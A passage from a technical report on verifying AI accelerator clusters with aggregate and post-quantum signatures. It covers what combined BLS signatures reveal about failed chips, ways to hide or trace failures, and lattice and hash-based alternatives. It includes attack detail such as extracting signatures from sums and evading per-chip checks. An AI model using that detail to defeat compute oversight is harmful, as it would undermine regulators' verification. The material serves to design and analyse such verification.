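| Rack controllers can only add, but the operator keeps the signatures | Search by halving at the top | 9.6 MB of temporary storage and under 0.6 s for 10 invalid signatures |
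| Nobody can return to the individual signatures | Fault-tolerant sums | 50 kB for up to 5 faults |

Checking at the rack is the best choice for most clusters. A controller can check all 100 signatures at once, find an invalid one and have the chip sign again within milliseconds, while other racks carry on. This might take a fifth of a second on a controller as slow as the Raspberry Pi that Sie and colleagues tested. The operator should still keep the signatures until the verifier accepts the round, so that it can search them by halving if an error occurs higher up.

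Fault-tolerant sums make sense when the aggregator can't check signatures and the verifier can't ask for them again, for example over a one-way link. They also suit archives, which can be damaged long after the round. If each chip signed its own message and the archive later lost one message, a single combined signature could no longer confirm any of the others. With the 517 sums, the verifier could still confirm every other chip. An auditor checking only one chip could verify a single sum of about 2,100 signatures, which takes 0.8 seconds with distinct messages instead of 39.

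## What the combined signature reveals about which chips failed

To check the combined signature for the example cluster, the verifier must know which 110 chips to treat separately. The operator may not want to disclose this list because it shows which hardware is broken or running vulnerable firmware. Published protocols differ in how much they report, but with BLS an operator can't rely on keeping the list secret by leaving it out.

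### How much a protocol reports

*LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a scale called quality of swarm attestation. The scale ranks protocols by how much a verifier learns about a swarm, a group of devices that it checks together.

| Level | What the verifier learns | Result for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether every device passed | No |
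| Intermediate | More than that, but not which devices passed | 99,890 passed |
| List | Which devices passed | The positions of the 110 exceptions |
| Full | The list and how the devices are connected | The 110 positions and a map of the network |

Ahmadi and colleagues surveyed 40 protocols and placed them on this scale, counting two variants of one protocol separately. Of the 41 entries, 31, including SANA, provide only a list, seven are purely binary, and three offer a choice. One of those three, FADIA, has a setting for how many measurements go into each aggregate, so it can report on single devices, groups or the whole swarm. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that lists are preferred because somebody has to repair or disconnect the device after a failure.

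SEDA's verifier receives a count of the devices that passed, which Carpent and colleagues would call an intermediate result. But the survey reserves that term for protocols that identify healthy groups, and it classes SEDA as binary because the verifier only checks whether the count is complete. On a large cluster, a count is much more useful than a yes or no. If each of 100,000 chips has a 99.9 per cent chance of being healthy, a binary result will practically never be "yes".

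No protocol in the survey reaches the full level. Carpent and colleagues outline how their protocol, LISA-s, could reach it by having each device report the devices below it as a tree instead of a set. A regulator that limits how many chips may be connected might want such a map. However, the tree shows only the paths the reports took, which may differ from the links that carry training data.

The scale also doesn't measure why a device failed. SANA gives the firmware hash of each outdated device. In LISA-s, a device that finds the wrong hash in its own memory stops without sending a report, so on the example cluster the verifier could not tell the 100 outdated chips from the 10 silent ones.

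Even on SANA's list, some entries have stronger evidence than others. An outdated chip has signed its actual measurements, which proves its state, but there is no proof that a silent chip is faulty. Ahmadi and colleagues call a protocol's verdicts strongly correct if "unhealthy" is as reliable as "healthy", and weakly correct if only "healthy" is reliable.

### The shortest possible list

There are C(100,000, 110) ≈ 2^1,235 ways to choose 110 chips from 100,000, so a code that can identify any such set needs about 1,235 bits, or 154 bytes.

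| Way of naming the 110 chips | Size |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 154 bytes |
| Gaps between successive positions, in a suitable code | about 156 bytes |
| Positions of 17 bits each | 234 bytes |
| One bit for every chip in the cluster | 12.5 kB |

The simple list of positions is short enough for any practical purpose. Using one bit per chip instead would take less space only if more than 5,882 chips failed. Recording which of the 110 chips are silent, and which of two old versions each of the others runs, takes at least another 18 bytes if the two versions are equally common.

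Reporting by rack would save very little data. If the exceptions are scattered at random, about 104 of the 1,000 racks contain at least one, and a bit for each rack takes 125 bytes. The reason to report at an intermediate level such as the rack is therefore that it discloses less about which chips failed.

### What the signature gives away without a list

Suppose the operator sends only the combined signature σ. The ordinary check fails, but the verifier can use the failure to work out who is missing. It computes the value it would expect if every chip had signed the default message M, and divides it by the value it received:

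e(apk, H(M)) / e(P, σ)

If only chip j is missing, the result is e(pkⱼ, H(M)). The verifier can compute this value for every chip on the register and see which one matches.

In the toy group, chips A, B and C have the public keys 7P, 19P and 30P, and the message hashes to 45Q. The values for the three chips are g^12, g^47 and g^37, so the verifier expects their product, g^96. It receives g^59 instead. The quotient is g^37, which matches C's value, so C is missing.

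For 100,000 chips this takes about 100,000 pairings. The verifier can't compute them before the round, because H(M) depends on the nonce. They take about 50 seconds on one core at Constantine's speed of 498 microseconds per pairing.

If two chips are missing, the quotient is the product of their values. To identify them, the verifier stores all 100,000 values in a lookup table, divides the quotient by each value in turn and checks whether the result is in the table. Identifying more than two missing chips takes longer. The estimates below assume that multiplying two pairing values takes two microseconds.

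| Missing chips | Combinations to try | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 chips | 50 seconds |
| 2 | 100,000 chips, with a lookup table | Less than a second more |
| 3 | 5 billion pairs | 3 hours |
| 4 | 5 billion pairs, with a 40 GB table of pairs | 6 hours |
| 5 | 170 trillion groups of three, with the same table | 10 years |

The verifier can find an outdated chip in a similar way. The chip signed a different message, but the verifier can probably reconstruct that message from the manufacturer's published measurements and then compute two pairings per chip instead of one.

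This search would not find the 10 silent chips if they could be anywhere in the cluster. The signature doesn't contain enough information to identify all 110 exceptions. The group has about 2^255 elements, so roughly 2^980 different sets of 110 chips would produce the same quotient. The search usually has a single answer only when 18 or fewer chips are missing.

The verifier can still confirm a guess with one ordinary check, however many chips are missing. If it suspects that the 10 missing chips are all in one particular rack of 100, it needs to try only about 75 million groups of five, which takes around five minutes. If it once received a complete list, it can test that list in the next round and then try lists that differ by one or two chips. Omitting the list therefore protects an operator only against a verifier that knows very little about the cluster.

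The operator could instead send the sum of the missing keys as a single point. This makes the search easier, because the verifier can compare the point with sums of registered keys without computing any pairings. The keys stay the same from round to round, so the verifier can also reuse its tables.

### Subtracting one sum from another

Two combined signatures on the same message can reveal more than either one alone. If one verifier receives 96Q for chips A, B and C, and another receives 59Q for A and B, they can subtract the second sum from the first to get 37Q, which is C's signature.

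An operator could expose a chip's signature by accident, by sending a preliminary result and then a corrected one that includes a late chip. Anyone who has both can extract the late chip's signature and identify the chip by trying the registered keys. Similarly, if an operator leaves a confidential group of 500 chips out of one customer's version, anyone who has both that version and the full one can extract the group's combined signature.

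A single sum doesn't have this weakness. In the earlier rogue-key example, the attacker computed 83Q, the joint signature of the keys 17P and 23P, without knowing either secret key. An attacker who could split joint signatures could extract the honest chip's signature, 58Q, from this sum and so forge it. Splitting a sum must therefore be as hard as forging a BLS signature. Cryptographers call the general version, for signatures on different messages, the k-element aggregate extraction assumption. Coron and Naccache proved in 2003 that it is equivalent to the Diffie–Hellman assumption.

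Kaidel (2019), in *Fault-Tolerance and Deaggregation Security of Aggregate Signatures*, studies what happens when an attacker has more material. Kaidel calls resistance to such extraction deaggregation security, defines several strengths of it, and shows that a scheme can resist forgery without having any of them. Kaidel also proves that fault-tolerant aggregate signatures can't have any of them. For example, the 517 overlapping sums described earlier let a verifier confirm some chips when others have failed, and for the same reason they let anyone who receives them pass on a valid signature for a subset of about 2,100 chips.

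An operator can prevent subtraction between audiences by putting a different label in each audience's message. Each chip then has to sign once per audience, and each signature takes a fraction of a millisecond on a fast processor. Within one audience, the operator should release only one sum per round.

### What many rounds add

A verifier can recognize a chip across rounds as long as the chip keeps its BLS key. If the chip at position 48,213 is silent in three successive rounds, the verifier knows it is the same chip each time, even without a serial number. An hourly list of 110 positions adds up to only 2 MB a year, so anyone who receives the lists can store a complete history.

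Such a history shows how often chips break, how long repairs take and how quickly the operator installs new firmware. It may also reveal part of the layout, because chips that repeatedly fail together probably share a power supply or a switch. Shuffling the positions wouldn't hide this, since the keys still identify the chips.

Several protocols in the survey treat a long absence as a sign of physical tampering, because they assume an attacker has to take a device offline to open it. To apply that rule, the verifier needs a history that links each chip's absences. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) proposes a measure of quality over time to complement the scale for swarms. Its devices measure themselves on a schedule and store the results for the verifier to collect later. The quality depends on the time between measurements and the time between collections. Malware that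 arrives and leaves between two measurements goes undetected, but any measurement taken while it is present remains as evidence.

### Why operators object

If a regulator doesn't know which chip failed, it can't inspect the chip, revoke its key or check whether the same chip was missing last week. In the example cluster, the operator could use the same 110 chips for forbidden work in every round, and a verifier that received only the total would not detect this.

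The operator's concern is also reasonable, because an attacker can use a list of outdated chips to choose targets, and a competitor could use failure rates to estimate costs. The register alone shows how many chips the operator owns. *SPARK* (Hellemans, El Kassem and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for car makers, who keep the correct firmware of a car's control units confidential even though other cars and roadside equipment may need to check that the units are sound. *PRIVÉ* (El Kassem, Hellemans and colleagues, 2025) warns that disclosing which device reported what could let others recognise a particular vehicle or track its driver's behaviour.

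SANA leaves confidentiality to secure channels. Encrypting the result in transit hides it from outsiders, but the verifier still sees everything. Limiting what the verifier learns requires changing the signature scheme.

### Naming the signers without storing every key

Any scheme that lets a verifier identify the signers has to send information about who they are. In *Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys*, Boneh, Partap and Waters call a multi-signature accountable if a tracing algorithm can recover the set of signers from it. They point out that such a signature must encode that set.

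They shrink the key material. In their main scheme, the verifier stores a single group element, at most 96 bytes, instead of 100,000 public keys. The signature consists of two group elements plus the list of signers. The aggregator stores one element per chip, and the number of steps needed to set up the keys grows with the square of the number of chips. For 100,000 chips that is 10 billion steps, which would take about an hour and a half on one core if each step were as fast as adding two points in G1. A variant with a verification key of about 316 elements reduces the setup to about 32 million steps.

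A verifier with only the short key can't search for the missing chips because it doesn't have the chips' individual keys, but it doesn't need to, since the signature includes the list. The scheme doesn't give the operator any secrecy, but it is useful for small devices that apply their own rule to the list, such as requiring a minimum number of signers in every rack.

### Proving only a count

The opposite approach is to prove that enough registered chips signed, without naming them. Boneh and colleagues compare their work with two 2023 schemes that do this for BLS, one by Das et al. and one by Garg et al. The aggregator adds up the signers' keys itself and sends the sum with the signature, along with a short proof that it computed the sum correctly from registered keys. The proof can also cover how many keys were added. The whole signature takes eight or nine group elements, less than 900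 bytes.

Like Marlin, both schemes need a trusted setup. Preparing the keys again takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of chips.

These signatures have no tracing algorithm, but they can still reveal which chips failed because they contain the sum of the signers' keys in plain form. A verifier that has the register can subtract this sum from the aggregate public key of all registered chips, which leaves the sum of the missing keys, and then search for those keys as described above. Hiding a small number of failures would require a proof that also conceals the sum and the signature, which takes more computation.

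A count also allows the operator to exempt the same 110 chips in every round. To limit this, the verifier could name 1,000 random positions each round and require individual answers from those chips. The sample would include at least one of the 110 with a probability of about 67 per cent per round, rising to more than 99 per cent over five rounds. On average, the verifier would learn the identity of only about one failing chip per round.

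### Letting only one party trace

In some designs, everyone can check the signature, but only a designated tracer can find out who signed. For example, the aggregator can encrypt the list of signers to the tracer and prove that the encrypted list is correct. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) defines a stricter standard for threshold signatures, in which neither the public nor the machines that combine the signatures can determine the threshold or the signers, and separate machines do the tracing.

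For a cluster, the tracer could be an international inspectorate, while customers and insurers see only that the check passed. The encrypted list has to be at least as long as the list it hides. It also needs padding, because a longer list would otherwise indicate more failures. Padding every list to 1,000 positions takes about 2.1 kB.

### Group signatures in cars

SPARK and PRIVÉ apply designated tracing to swarms of devices. Both build on Direct Anonymous Attestation, a method that lets a security chip prove it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. The verifier supplies a value called the basename, and two signatures by the same device are linkable exactly when they use the same basename. If the verifier used each round's nonce as the basename, it could detect a chip that signs twice in the same round but couldn't track that chip across rounds.

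In SPARK, small control units report to a gateway that contains a standard security chip, the TPM 2.0. The gateway checks the units' measurements and doesn't pass them on. A policy in the TPM releases the signing key only if the gateway's own software is in the correct state, so a valid signature shows that the software is in that state without disclosing any measurement. The units' keys are tied to the gateway's key, which prevents a dishonest gateway from substituting a healthy unit's result for a faulty one's. If attestation fails, a certified tracer can identify the device.

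PRIVÉ combines group signatures with BLS. Each small device signs with a certified short-term key, called its pseudonym, and the gateways aggregate these signatures. Each gateway then attaches its own group signature, which can't be combined with the others. El Kassem and colleagues assume that the verifier follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as it can, and exclude physical attacks.

If a cluster used this design with its 1,000 rack controllers as gateways, each round would produce 1,000 group signatures. The chips would also need new pseudonyms for every round to avoid being linked. The verifier could then no longer use a stored aggregate public key and would have to receive 4.8 MB of new keys each round.

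Silent chips are even harder to identify, because a tracer works by opening signatures and these chips haven't produced any. If a policy blocks the key on outdated firmware, the 100 outdated chips don't sign either. The tracer would have to identify the 99,890 chips that did sign and find the other 110 by elimination, unless the rack controllers named them. Those controllers belong to the party under inspection, so a regulator can trust them less than a carmaker can trust the gateways in its cars.

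### A proof that reveals only the number of devices

Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues (2026), in *PIRANHAS*, criticise both designs because the gateways still know which device is which. They add that PRIVÉ's verifier has to know the devices' identities and valid states, although PRIVÉ's designers present it as hiding identities from the verifier. Their own protocol hides the devices from everyone, including each other, and tells the verifier only how many passed:

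1. The manufacturer chooses future challenges and computes the response that each device should give to each one. It puts commitments to a device's responses into a hash tree and signs the root.
2. When a challenge becomes public, the device's protected hardware computes the response. The device then makes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the response belongs to some signed tree without revealing which tree.
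3. The device also computes a tag from the challenge and a secret key. The tag is the same if the device answers twice, but looks unrelated in the next round.
4. Neighbouring devices merge their proofs in pairs. Each merged proof shows that the two earlier ones were valid, until a single proof covers the whole swarm.
5. The verifier checks this proof and counts the different tags.

Hofmann and colleagues tested two proof systems, Plonky2 and UltraHonk, on a recent laptop. Plonky2 merged two proofs into a 130 kB proof in 0.36 seconds. UltraHonk took 6.4 seconds, but its merged proof was only 14.5 kB. Checking a proof took about 30 milliseconds or less with either system. On a Raspberry Pi 4, Plonky2 took 12 seconds to generate a device's own proof and 5.5 seconds to merge two proofs.

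The published estimates of the time for a whole round cover at most 128 devices. If 100,000 chips worked in parallel at the laptop's speed, 17 levels of merging with Plonky2 would take about six seconds, plus two for the chips' own proofs. That is fast, but the result isn't compact because the verifier also needs every tag. At an assumed 32 bytes each, the tags take 3.2 MB, a third as much as separate ECDSA signatures.

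The manufacturer's role is a bigger obstacle. The manufacturer would have to prepare 876 million responses to cover a year of hourly rounds for the cluster, and new ones whenever the approved firmware changed. It also knows every device's secret key and every future challenge, so it could forge any response, and a state that distrusts a rival's chip maker would gain nothing from the anonymity.

### An anonymous register

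Ordinary BLS can provide part of this privacy if the chips change their keys regularly. Once a month, each chip generates a new key and registers it with an inspectorate, which checks the chip's identity as before. The inspectorate then publishes the new keys in random order, without certificates or serial numbers. Other verifiers can still check every round and see which positions failed, but only the inspectorate can match a position to a physical chip.

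By the earlier estimates, each registration takes a little over two minutes of computing on one core, plus the time to look up revoked certificates. Each verifier downloads 14.4 MB of keys and proofs a month. The default message, the four-pairing check and the short list of exceptions stay the same. Verifiers can link failures within a month but not directly across months, although they still see the size of the cluster and the number of failures. They also have to trust the inspectorate's claim that each key belongs to a real chip.

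Silent chips can't register new keys and would drop off the register at the end of the month, so the inspectorate has to carry them over as missing until someone finds them.

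## Replacing BLS with post-quantum signatures

BLS and ECDSA are secure only as long as nobody can calculate a secret key from the matching public key, which a large quantum computer could do. Nobody is known to have built one, but AI chips sold today contain keys that will stay in use for years. Post-quantum signatures are those that should withstand attacks by such a computer.

### What a quantum computer would do to BLS

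In both schemes, a signer's public key pk is sk·P. Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, finds sk from a repeating pattern in the sum

f(x, y) = x·P + y·pk

Because pk = sk·P, the function f(x, y) = x·P + y·pk keeps the same value when x increases by sk and y decreases by 1. In a toy group with pk = 7P, the inputs (0, 1) and (7, 0) both give 7P. At real key sizes, an ordinary computer would have to find two such inputs among an astronomical number. A quantum computer can evaluate f on all inputs in superposition and then apply a Fourier transform, which reveals the spacing between matching inputs and therefore sk. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so longer keys would delay the attack only slightly.

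One run of the algorithm would do more damage to BLS than to ECDSA, because the secret key for the aggregate public key is the sum of all the chips' secret keys. For the toy chips A, B and C, the aggregate public key is 56P. An attacker who recovers the 56 can compute the three chips' combined signature, 56 × 45Q = 96Q. On the example cluster, one run would let the attacker declare all 100,000 chips healthy in every later round. Proofs of possession don't prevent this, because every key on the list is genuine. With registered ECDSA keys and separate signatures, the attacker would need one run for each chip.

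Quantum computers weaken hash functions much less than they weaken BLS. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures* (Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer, 2026) notes that they speed up brute-force search only quadratically, which longer hashes can offset. Firmware measurements and hash trees can therefore stay as they are.

Verifiers who checked a round before anyone had a quantum computer that could break BLS can still rely on their results. An archive can't later prove a record is genuine from its signature alone, because a forged signature would look the same. It would also need evidence that it held the record before then, such as a hash of the record published at the time.

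Hardware is the slowest part to replace. On the H100, for example, the identity key and the first layer of boot code are permanent. If such code checks firmware with a quantum-vulnerable signature, an attacker with a capable quantum computer could sign firmware that sends false reports. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. *Quantum Disruption* describes a proposal by the US standards institute NIST to disallow all quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035. A chip installed in 2028 and used for eight years would still be running after that date.

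### The announcements of December 2026

Quantum computers are no longer the only concern. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

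The statement does not mention any specific algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods, so readers cannot tell from it whether BLS12-381, P-384 or any other curve is affected.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their own move. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) mentions a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, the agency's list of approved algorithms. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

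Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said that BLS12-381, the curve that most BLS software uses, was no longer in a "comfortable security range" and that nation-state attackers might be able to break it, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026). Maldonado (2026), in *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum*, adds that Ethereum has accelerated its work on post-quantum consensus but has set no date. Buterin's remark is an opinion, and no attack on the curve has become public. Still, a chip designer who builds in BLS12-381 now should plan for having to replace it.

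### Why the new signatures can't be added

NIST finalised two post-quantum signature standards in 2024. ML-DSA is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and SLH-DSA uses only hash functions. NIST has also selected Falcon, a more compact lattice scheme that it calls FN-DSA. Lie and Marsh expected the FN-DSA standard in late 2026 or early 2027.

| Scheme | One signature | One public key | 100,000 signatures |
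|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | 9.6 MB |
| Falcon-512 | 666 bytes | 897 bytes | 67 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes | 331 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | 786 MB |

With ML-DSA, the signatures on the reports would take up more space than the 307 MB of measurement hashes. Compressing the signatures would therefore save far more space than it does with ECDSA, but it is also much harder.

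A Falcon signature consists of two lists of small numbers, s₁ and s₂, and the verifier checks that

s₁ + s₂·h = H(m)

where h is the chip's public key. Anyone can find large numbers that satisfy this equation, but only the holder of the secret key can find small ones. Each chip's s₂ multiplies a different h, so adding the signatures fails for the same reason as with ECDSA. ML-DSA resembles Schnorr signatures and has the same difficulty, since each signer hashes its own random value together with the message. SLH-DSA signatures consist of hash values, which have no useful sums at all.

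Kniep and colleagues write that no known post-quantum scheme keeps the combined signature the same length however many devices sign. Lie and Marsh set a more lenient target for a BLS replacement, at most 1 kB for 128 to 2,048 signers, and know of no post-quantum scheme that meets it.

### Proving that hash-based signatures are valid

Ethereum's developers plan to use signatures built from hash functions and to compress them with a succinct proof, much as BEATS does for ECDSA.

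The basic component is a chain of hashes. For each chain, a chip picks a random value, hashes it 15 times and publishes the last result. To sign the digit 3, it reveals the value after three hashes. The verifier hashes this value 12 more times and compares the result with the published one. An attacker could turn the signature on 3 into one on 7 by hashing four more times. To prevent this, the chip also signs a checksum on another chain, which in the simplest case is 15 minus the digit. Changing the 3 to a 7 would lower the checksum from 12 to 8, and nobody can compute backwards from the twelfth hash to the eighth. A 256-bit message hash has 64 four-bit digits, so it needs 64 chains plus a few for the checksum.

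This kind of key can safely sign only one message. If the chip also signed the digit 10, whose checksum is 5, an attacker would have the digit's chain from 3 onwards and the checksum's chain from 5 onwards. The attacker could then forge a signature on 7, whose checksum is 8.

To sign repeatedly, the chip generates many one-time keys and builds a hash tree from their public halves. The root of the tree is the chip's long-term public key. Each signature contains the one-time signature, the key's number and the hashes that connect the key to the root. Kniep and colleagues list a version of XMSS, a standard scheme of this type, with about a million one-time keys, 1.7 kB signatures and a 52-byte public key.

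The cluster could then compress the signatures as follows:

1. Each chip signs the default message with its one-time key for the round.
2. An aggregator checks the signatures with a program that records every step of the calculation in a table.
3. The aggregator puts the table into a hash tree. The root determines a set of random checks, and the aggregator publishes the results with the hashes needed to verify them.
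4. Other aggregators merge such proofs by proving that they have checked the earlier ones.

Proofs that depend on pairings, such as Marlin's, are unsuitable because a quantum computer could forge them. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Says Ethereum Is Preparing for Post-Quantum and AI Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports that the foundation has built WHIR, a hash-based proof system, into leanVM, its software for these proofs. The signatures can use a hash function designed to take little computation to prove, such as Poseidon. Standard hashes work on individual bits, which proof systems handle inefficiently.

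leanMultisig combines such signatures, each about 1.5 kB according to Kniep and colleagues. With about 1,000 signers, the combined proof is about 400 kB and takes two to three seconds to generate and about 30 milliseconds to check. Lie and Marsh give a size of only tens of kilobytes for proofs from the same line of work, but with individual signatures of 2 to 5 kB. A prover can usually make these proofs shorter by adjusting their parameters and spending more time. Lie and Marsh give no proving time for their figure, so 400 kB is the safer number for planning.

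At this rate, one machine would need three to five minutes for 100,000 chips, compared with at least 37 minutes for ECDSA signatures with BEATS. A hundred machines could do it in a few seconds, plus the time to merge their proofs. Without merging, the hundred proofs would take up 40 MB. LeanMultisig also requires a common message, so the operator of the example cluster would send the signatures of the 100 outdated chips separately, adding 150 kB.

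EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* (2026) reports a concern that proving could become concentrated among operators with stronger hardware. A cluster doesn't have this problem because one operator owns all its hardware.

### Combining lattice signatures

An aggregator can also take ordinary Falcon signatures, which are based on lattices, and prove that for each chip it knows small numbers s₁ and s₂ that satisfy that chip's equation. In LaBRADOR, a proof system also based on lattices, the aggregator first commits to all these numbers, then uses random multipliers to fold them into a much shorter list. It repeats this procedure on the shorter list until little is left to send, and at each stage it also shows that the original numbers were small.

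With about 1,000 signers, a version of this built with the LaZer software library compresses 666 kB of Falcon signatures into a proof of about 70 kB in half a second. The chips may sign different messages. However, checking the proof takes about 250 milliseconds, while checking the 1,000 signatures separately takes at most 40 milliseconds. The saving is also smaller with fewer signers. For 128 signers, Lie and Marsh give a proof size of about 60 kB, compared with 85 kB for the separate signatures. If a signature arrives late, the aggregator can't simply add it to a finished proof.

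Synchronised multi-signatures are closer to BLS because the aggregator adds signatures together. Everyone shares a fixed multiplier, which is 37 in a toy version with arithmetic modulo 101. Each chip has two small secret numbers and multiplies each by 37 to get the two parts of its public key. Its signature is the first secret times the message hash, which is 2 in this example, plus the second secret.

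| Chip | Secrets | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 3 | 74 and 10 | 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 |
| B | 1 and 4 | 37 and 47 | 1 × 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Sum | | 10 and 57 | 13 |

The verifier computes 37 × 13 = 481, which leaves a remainder of 77, and checks that this equals 10 × 2 + 57 and that 13 is small. Anyone could solve the toy version by dividing by 37, but the real scheme replaces each number with a long list of numbers, and finding a small solution is then as hard as a well-studied lattice problem. As in batch verification, small random weights stop errors and rogue keys from cancelling out.

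Each pair of secrets can sign only once. If chip A also signed a message with hash 3, its signature would be 9, and subtracting its earlier signature, 7, would reveal its first secret. Each chip therefore needs a new pair for every round, and a tree connects its pairs to one long-term key. The tree uses a hash that preserves addition, so the aggregator can also add up the chips' paths through the tree. All chips must use the same position in the tree, which is why cryptographers call these schemes synchronised. The sums grow as more chips sign, so the designer must set a maximum number of signers in advance.

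Squirrel and Chipmunk introduced this approach in 2022 and 2023. For 1,024 signers, Lie and Marsh give combined signature sizes of about 36 kB for Squirrel and 20 kB for Chipmunk. For 1,000 signers, Kniep and colleagues give about 185 kB for the newer Lemur scheme. Lie and Marsh's figures, which they describe as approximate, are probably too low, because a newer scheme is unlikely to produce signatures nine times larger than Chipmunk's.

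| Scheme, with about 1,000 signers | One signature | Combined signature | Time to combine | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, sent separately | 666 bytes | Up to 666 kB | None | Up to 40 ms |
| Falcon with LaZer | 666 bytes | 70 kB | 0.5 s | 250 ms |
| Lemur | 78 kB | 185 kB | 1 s | 15 ms |
| leanMultisig | 1.5 kB | 400 kB | 2 to 3 s | 30 ms |
| BLS | 48 to 96 bytes | 48 to 96 bytes | 1 ms | 0.3 to 0.5 ms |

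Kniep and colleagues collected the timings from each scheme's developers, who measured them on different hardware. Every scheme also needs a list of signers.

The shortest post-quantum result in the table is more than 700 times as long as a BLS signature. But the proofs and sums grow slowly, so they save more space over separate signatures as the number of signers increases. For 100,000 chips, Falcon with LaZer might take a few hundred kilobytes, instead of 67 MB for separate Falcon signatures. If its running times grow in proportion to the number of signers, combining would take 50 seconds and checking 25. With Lemur, the 100,000 individual signatures take up 7.8 GB before they are combined. An AI cluster's internal network could carry that once an hour, but small devices on slow links could not.

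*Quantum Disruption* reports that the Algorand blockchain has published post-quantum certificates, called state proofs, since 2022. They are based on Falcon and typically take 600 to 900 kB. Each contains a random sample of the signatures in a hash tree, which proves that a large share of the signers took part but would not reveal that a few were missing. Spot checks on a signed summary have the same limitation.

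Kniep and colleagues avoid combining signatures. In their protocol, every computer broadcasts its vote, and once it has seen enough matching votes, it broadcasts an approval. The messages are short, but their number grows with the square of the number of participants, so 100,000 chips would send about 10 billion messages of each type. Participants also learn the result by observing the messages themselves, so one of them would have to hand over the individual signatures to convince an outside verifier.

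### Using the round number as the key number

Keeping track of used keys is the main difficulty with leanSig-style signatures and synchronised multi-signatures. According to Lie and Marsh, a signer with these stateful keys must use each one-time key at most once, must not return to an earlier state after a crash or a restored backup, and should discard any key it may already have used.

These rules are easier to follow in attestation than in most other uses, because the rounds already happen in order. If every chip uses key number 5,000 in round 5,000, the chips stay synchronised without coordinating, and a chip that misses a round wastes only one key.

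However, the round number alone doesn't prevent key reuse. An operator could send two requests for round 5,000 with different nonces and obtain two signatures from the same key. The chip has to store the highest round number it has answered, in memory that the operator can't reset, and update that number before it outputs the signature. SANA's devices already keep a counter of this kind to reject old requests.

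A false request for round one million would make the chip skip nearly all its keys. The chip should therefore check that the request comes from an authorised verifier, or reject requests for rounds far ahead.

| One-time keys in the tree | One round per hour | One round every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2^10, about 1,000 | 43 days | 4 days |
| 2^16, about 66,000 | 7.5 years | 7.5 months |
| 2^18, about 262,000 | 30 years | 2.5 years |
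| 2^20, about 1 million | 120 years | 10 years |

A tree with 2^18 keys would outlast any AI chip at one round per hour, and 2^20 keys would be enough even at one round every five minutes. If the chip signs twice per round, for example for two audiences, it needs twice as many keys. If a signature is lost, the chip can safely sign the same message again as long as it produces exactly the same signature.

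Generating a tree of 2^20 keys takes about 800 million hash steps. A processor that computes ten million a second would need 80 seconds, and a security processor a hundred times slower would need more than two hours. The chip generates the tree only once, before it registers.

Signing then takes very little computation. Kniep and colleagues list a one-time scheme with 1,168-byte signatures that take 6.7 microseconds to make and 6 microseconds to check on a laptop. Checking 100,000 signatures would take about 0.6 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for P-384. A verifier with a fast connection could therefore receive every signature separately, at about 165 MB per round including the paths through the trees. Longer hash chains reduce the signature to 592 bytes, but checking it takes about seven times as long.

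### QUASI: signing only a part of the message

Ioffe and Malkhi (2026), in *QUASI*, published a different way to shorten hash-based evidence in November 2026. They consider groups that have already agreed on a statement and only need to convince outsiders of it. In that case no member has to sign the whole statement:

1. An error-correcting code expands the statement's 32-byte hash to 96 bytes. The expanded versions of two different statements have the same byte in at most 31 of the 96 positions.
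2. Each member has a few randomly assigned positions and signs only the bytes in those positions, with a one-time hash-based key.
3. Anyone can collect such shares from two thirds of the members. If no more than a third of all members are dishonest, over half of these shares are honest.
4. If the honest shares cover at least 32 positions, no other statement can match all of them.

With 862 members, signing two bytes each keeps the chance of a gap in this coverage below one in 2^128, even if an attacker chooses whom to corrupt after seeing the positions. With 310 members, each has to sign three bytes. Ioffe and Malkhi count these as 16-fold and 10.7-fold savings over signing all 32 bytes.

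The saving in transmitted data would be smaller. Two bytes also need a checksum, so a share takes about four hash chains instead of 34. With 24-byte hashes, the chains take up 96 bytes instead of 816. If the key comes from a tree with 2^20 entries, the signer must also send a 480-byte path, for a total of 576 bytes instead of 1,296. Ioffe and Malkhi treat key management as a separate problem.

QUASI doesn't suit the example cluster, because its guarantee covers the group's statement and not each member's. It also assumes that no two honest members sign different statements in the same round. The 100 outdated chips would break that assumption by signing messages that name their old firmware. In a large group where each chip signs a single byte, an outdated chip's share has a one in 256 chance of also fitting the default message. The chance that at least one of the 100 could pass as healthy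 is about one in three.

QUASI would be more useful to a large group of independent verifiers who want to certify a shared register or the result of a round. In groups of up to about 70 members, a simpler version saves only about a third. Ioffe and Malkhi also propose using QUASI before a succinct proof, since the prover would have fewer hashes to process.

### Which mathematics to build into a chip

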